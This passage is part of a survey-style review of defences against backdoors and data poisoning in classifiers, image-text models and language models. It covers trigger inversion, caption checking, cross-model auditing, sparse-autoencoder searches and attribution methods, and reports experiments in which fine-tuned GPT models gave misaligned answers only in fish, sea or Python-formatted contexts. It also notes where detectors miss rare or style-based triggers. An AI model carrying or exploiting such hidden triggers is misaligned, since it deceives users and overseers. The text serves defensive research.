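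He et al. assume that a legitimate feature should be spread evenly across the labels. This is clearly false for words like "terrible" in film reviews, so they use the high threshold to avoid removing such words. But z also grows with the square root of n, so a common genuine feature can easily outscore a rare planted one. In the invented table of cars and frogs, "green" has a z of about 45 for the label "frog", compared with 44 before the poisoning. The planted combination "green car" gets only 5.4 because there are just 30 green cars, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also remove every green frog.

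The filter did work when the attacker poisoned only 1% of a dataset of questions and answers, missing 0.4% of the poisoned texts, but that 1% was still 1,000 texts. He et al. did not test style triggers, and they expect defenders to need new features as attacks change.

Two years later, the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still found only a few studies that treated poisoning as a spurious correlation. It suggests that methods that look for features whose link to the label holds in every environment might weaken backdoors, and that backdoor detectors might find accidental shortcuts. The second suggestion seems sound for a filter like this one, which scores planted and accidental words in the same way.

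### Reconstructing a fluent trigger

Someone who downloads a trained classifier can't count the words in its training data. They can try to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does for images, but the usual search tends to find strings of unrelated words. In one model from the TrojAI competition, the planted trigger was the word "tale", but the non-word "marven" was even better at producing the target label.

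Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, add a penalty for text that reads badly. Their method, SemInv, needs the model's weights, the list of labels and some ordinary texts, 20 in the experiments. For each label, it searches for five tokens (words or parts of words) that minimise

L + λ(|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| + ℓ(t))

SemInv searches for a trigger t that makes the classifier give a target label to texts containing it. The loss L is low when the classifier gives that label to x′, which is an original text x with t added. The search also penalises unfluent text through a term ℓ, weighted by λ = 0.1. A separate language model computes ℓ by summing −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it, so fluent text has a low ℓ. Because an optimiser can't move gradually from one word to another, SemInv adjusts a set of probabilities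 over the whole vocabulary. With the penalty, the search settled on "tale".

Clean classifiers also have phrases that change their answers, so finding one doesn't prove a backdoor. SemInv therefore measures how much the phrase's success depends on its position in the text, the text's original label, and how much of the phrase remains after shortening. Attackers often make a trigger work only in one place or on one class, so a large difference in success across these conditions suggests a planted trigger. Xie and colleagues chose the conditions by comparing 25 backdoored models with 25 clean ones. A trigger that works equally well across them might weaken this evidence.

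SemInv correctly classified 94.2% of the models in a sentiment test set, compared with 80.2% for a method designed to find any phrase that misleads a model. Its improvement over the best earlier trigger reconstruction method was much smaller, between 1.2% and 3.3% across three language tasks. Xie and colleagues report accuracy and a combined score, but not a false positive rate. If SemInv's errors were equally common on clean and backdoored models, and one model in a hundred had a backdoor, it would raise about six false alarms for each backdoor it caught.

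Further tests included triggers made of synonyms and sentence structures, but not topics or writing styles. SemInv adds words to a text, and adding a short phrase to a review doesn't give it a biblical style. *CLIBE* (2024) gives a similar reason why reconstruction struggles with such triggers. For one sentence-structure backdoor, the phrases "when you" and "if you" together reached an attack success rate of only 63%, and whether a scanner detected them depended on which clean texts it used. Texts that share only a style may have no phrase in common. Topic triggers are probably easier to reconstruct, since adding "banana" to a sentence makes it partly about fruit.

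The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports mixed results for trigger reconstruction in general. The method performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, but it can fail when the trigger resembles harmless data or when several triggers share a target. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) extends reconstruction by using a large language model to write the triggered texts, which could include a change of style, and then retrains the classifier on them. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies reconstruction to language models and recovers fixed words and phrases better than earlier methods, but these are very different from a trigger based on a topic.

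### Checking captions against outside knowledge

CLIP-style image-text models use one network to turn pictures into vectors and another to do the same for captions. Training moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The training pairs often come from the web, where an attacker can publish photographs of dogs with captions about boats. The attacker does not edit the photographs, so this attack meets both of Sun and colleagues' conditions, with "dog" as the trigger.

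Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, defend against this by checking whether a picture shows what its caption implies:

1. A language model reads the caption, or the name of the object, and lists things that the picture might show, such as paws or thick fur.
2. During training, the image-text model learns to match these descriptions to small regions of the picture.
3. A penalty discourages it from paying attention to regions that match no description.
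4. Pairs that match poorly overall count for less in training.

An image of a dog captioned as a boat shows no hull or sail, so the pair has little influence. The defender needs to control training and trust the language model's lists, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

The table shows the share of test pictures whose ten best-matching captions included one from the attacker's target class. CleanCLIP is an earlier defence that realigns the picture and caption networks separately. COCO and Flickr30k are collections of captioned photographs.

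| Dataset and attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | Semantic Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, dogs as boats | 82.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Flickr30k, dogs as boats | 82.2% | 36.6% | 2.5% |
| COCO, two attacks at once: dogs as boats | 99.6% | 89.2% | 6.5% |
| COCO, two attacks at once: trains as zebras | 98.0% | 89.2% | 0.0% |

These are large improvements, though each test used only 100 pictures. On COCO, the model's ability to find the right caption fell by about two percentage points or less. But on Flickr30k with two attacks, the share of pictures whose correct caption was among the top ten fell from 68.1% to 62.1%. Ishmam and Thomas don't report how many correct pairs were given less weight because they matched badly, which would be the closest measure to a false alarm rate.

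The language model's list serves as a rough task specification, but it describes what usually accompanies a word, including backgrounds. For the caption "A dog is running in the park", Ishmam and Thomas give trees as a suitable description, along with paws and sharp nails. A list for "waterbird" might well include water, and the defence would then preserve the shortcut. A list for "frog" would probably include green skin, so a green car captioned "frog" would match better than a dog captioned "boat". The other attacks in the study used patches and faint noise, so the study did not test a natural attribute that both classes share.

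### Asking several models the same question

For language models, Min and colleagues replace the missing list of labels with a comparison between models. Their audit, RAVEN, needs no access to weights or training data. The auditor chooses a topic, such as vaccination, and several perspectives on it, then writes questions about each. Every model answers every question six times, and another language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

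SE = −Σ p_k log p_k

RAVEN flags a model's answer if this entropy is at most 0.3, at least 60% of the other models disagree, and the suspicion score is at least 85 out of 100:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 only when all six answers mean the same, because by the formula a single answer with a different meaning raises the entropy to 0.45. Divergence depends on how many other models disagree and how strongly. If three of four disagree and divergence is 75, S is exactly 85.

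Min and colleagues tested the audit on a known case by fine-tuning four models on a small set of negative answers about one public figure. Afterwards, 88% of one model's answers about the figure were negative. RAVEN flagged between 71% and 100% of the questions about the figure, depending on the model.

Min and colleagues also audited five ordinary models, with 360 questions each. The paper lists 12 answers that reached the threshold, fewer than 1% of the 1,800 combinations of model and question, but anomalies appeared in nine of the 12 topics. In one case, an unmodified Llama 3.1 model was consistently negative about the same public figure and scored 85.0, while the version with the planted attitude averaged 87.5. A natural leaning can therefore score almost as high as a planted one, though this may depend on the question, since the paper reports that clean models scored low in the planting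 experiment.

RAVEN isn't meant to tell planted correlations from genuine features. Min and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and say that establishing manipulation would take independent evidence, such as records of the data or the fine-tuning. The score also doesn't measure whether the unusual answer is correct, so a model that is right when its peers share a mistake looks suspicious. RAVEN misses backdoors on topics outside the auditor's list and backdoors that most of the compared models share.

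### Looking for the concept inside the model

In a progress report on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assume instead that the defender can guess what a model might do, such as write insecure code, but not what would make it do so. They look for the trigger in the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This separate network rewrites a hidden layer's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a short description based on the texts that activate it.

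In the simplest version, the defender takes ordinary prompts, calculates which changes in the hidden layer would make the suspected response more likely, and ranks the features by how closely they match those changes. A more elaborate version learns a combination of a few features that produces the response when added to the activations. In both cases, the defender reads the descriptions of the top features and tests whether prompts about the subjects described trigger the response.

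The method worked on three simple backdoors in models based on Llama 3.1 8B. One model gave a fixed refusal to 91 of 100 prompts about fruit and to one of 100 other prompts. The two highest-ranked features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another worked out from the response alone that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

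The methods failed in more realistic cases. Another model had learned from invented documents that bananas endanger people with peanut allergies. When the researchers looked for the features that made it warn people about bananas, the top ones included features for food safety, thunderstorms and program syntax, but none for peanuts. They also tested an ordinary fact by looking for the features behind the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. A feature related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers, among unrelated features.

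The Mars example also shows that the search looks for any feature that causes a response, whether genuine or planted. The search has no false alarm rate because it always ranks some feature first, even in a clean model. The one refusal in 100 ordinary prompts measures how selective the planted behaviour was, not how often the search misleads a defender.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the trigger or the response in advance. It adapts data attribution to test whether a small set of trusted examples can account for a model's answer. The method makes many slight changes to the model's weights and records how the loss varies on each trusted example and on the new input, using the model's own answer as the label. If the model relies on the same weights for two inputs, their losses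 tend to rise and fall together. A low average correlation between the new input's loss and those of the trusted examples suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

The method's area under the ROC curve was at least 0.98 for each type of language-model backdoor tested, including models trained to disguise their activations. It relies on the trusted examples covering normal behaviour. In preliminary tests, it also flagged pictures unlike the training data. This is useful in some settings, but it suggests that the method could flag a harmless question on an unfamiliar subject. It might not flag a green car that a backdoored network labels "frog", because that answer would depend partly on the weights that recognise green frogs.

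A defender can also repair a model without finding the trigger. *CROW* (2024) fine-tunes a language model so that its hidden states stay more consistent. This reduced attack success from 89.1% to 3.5% in one test where mentioning a certain person or thing triggered the backdoor. Like PGBD for images, CROW doesn't determine whether a link was planted, so it may also weaken useful responses to context, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

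### Triggers that never appeared in training

All these defences become harder to apply when the trigger isn't in the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to cooking, in an ordinary version and one related to fish or the sea.

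With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for a way to make quick money in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and 0% for the ordinary versions of both questions. Accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness didn't fall. The training data contained no questions about maritime jobs or boredom, so the model had extended both the behaviour and the condition for it.

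A second experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure program code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if instructed to format them as Python code, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards did not fully remove the effect.

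Dubiński and colleagues also tested a precaution in which the training prompts present the bad behaviour as acceptable. The models then behaved well by default, but prompts that resembled the training prompts could still bring out misaligned answers, even if those prompts had the opposite meaning. A defender who searches only for triggers that share the training prompts' meaning could miss these.

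These links are backdoors only if somebody planted them, and you couldn't tell from the model's answers whether anyone did. The filter from He and colleagues wouldn't find the fish recipes directly either, because free text has no label for "poisonous". A person or another model would first have to judge whether each recipe is poisonous.

The low rates also make detection difficult. RAVEN flags only answers that agree all six times, so it would almost certainly miss behaviour that appears in 4.3% of answers. Even an auditor who happened to ask the right maritime question would need 69 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one. Records of the fine-tuning data would help, because a developer who knew about the fish recipes could ask many more questions about the sea.
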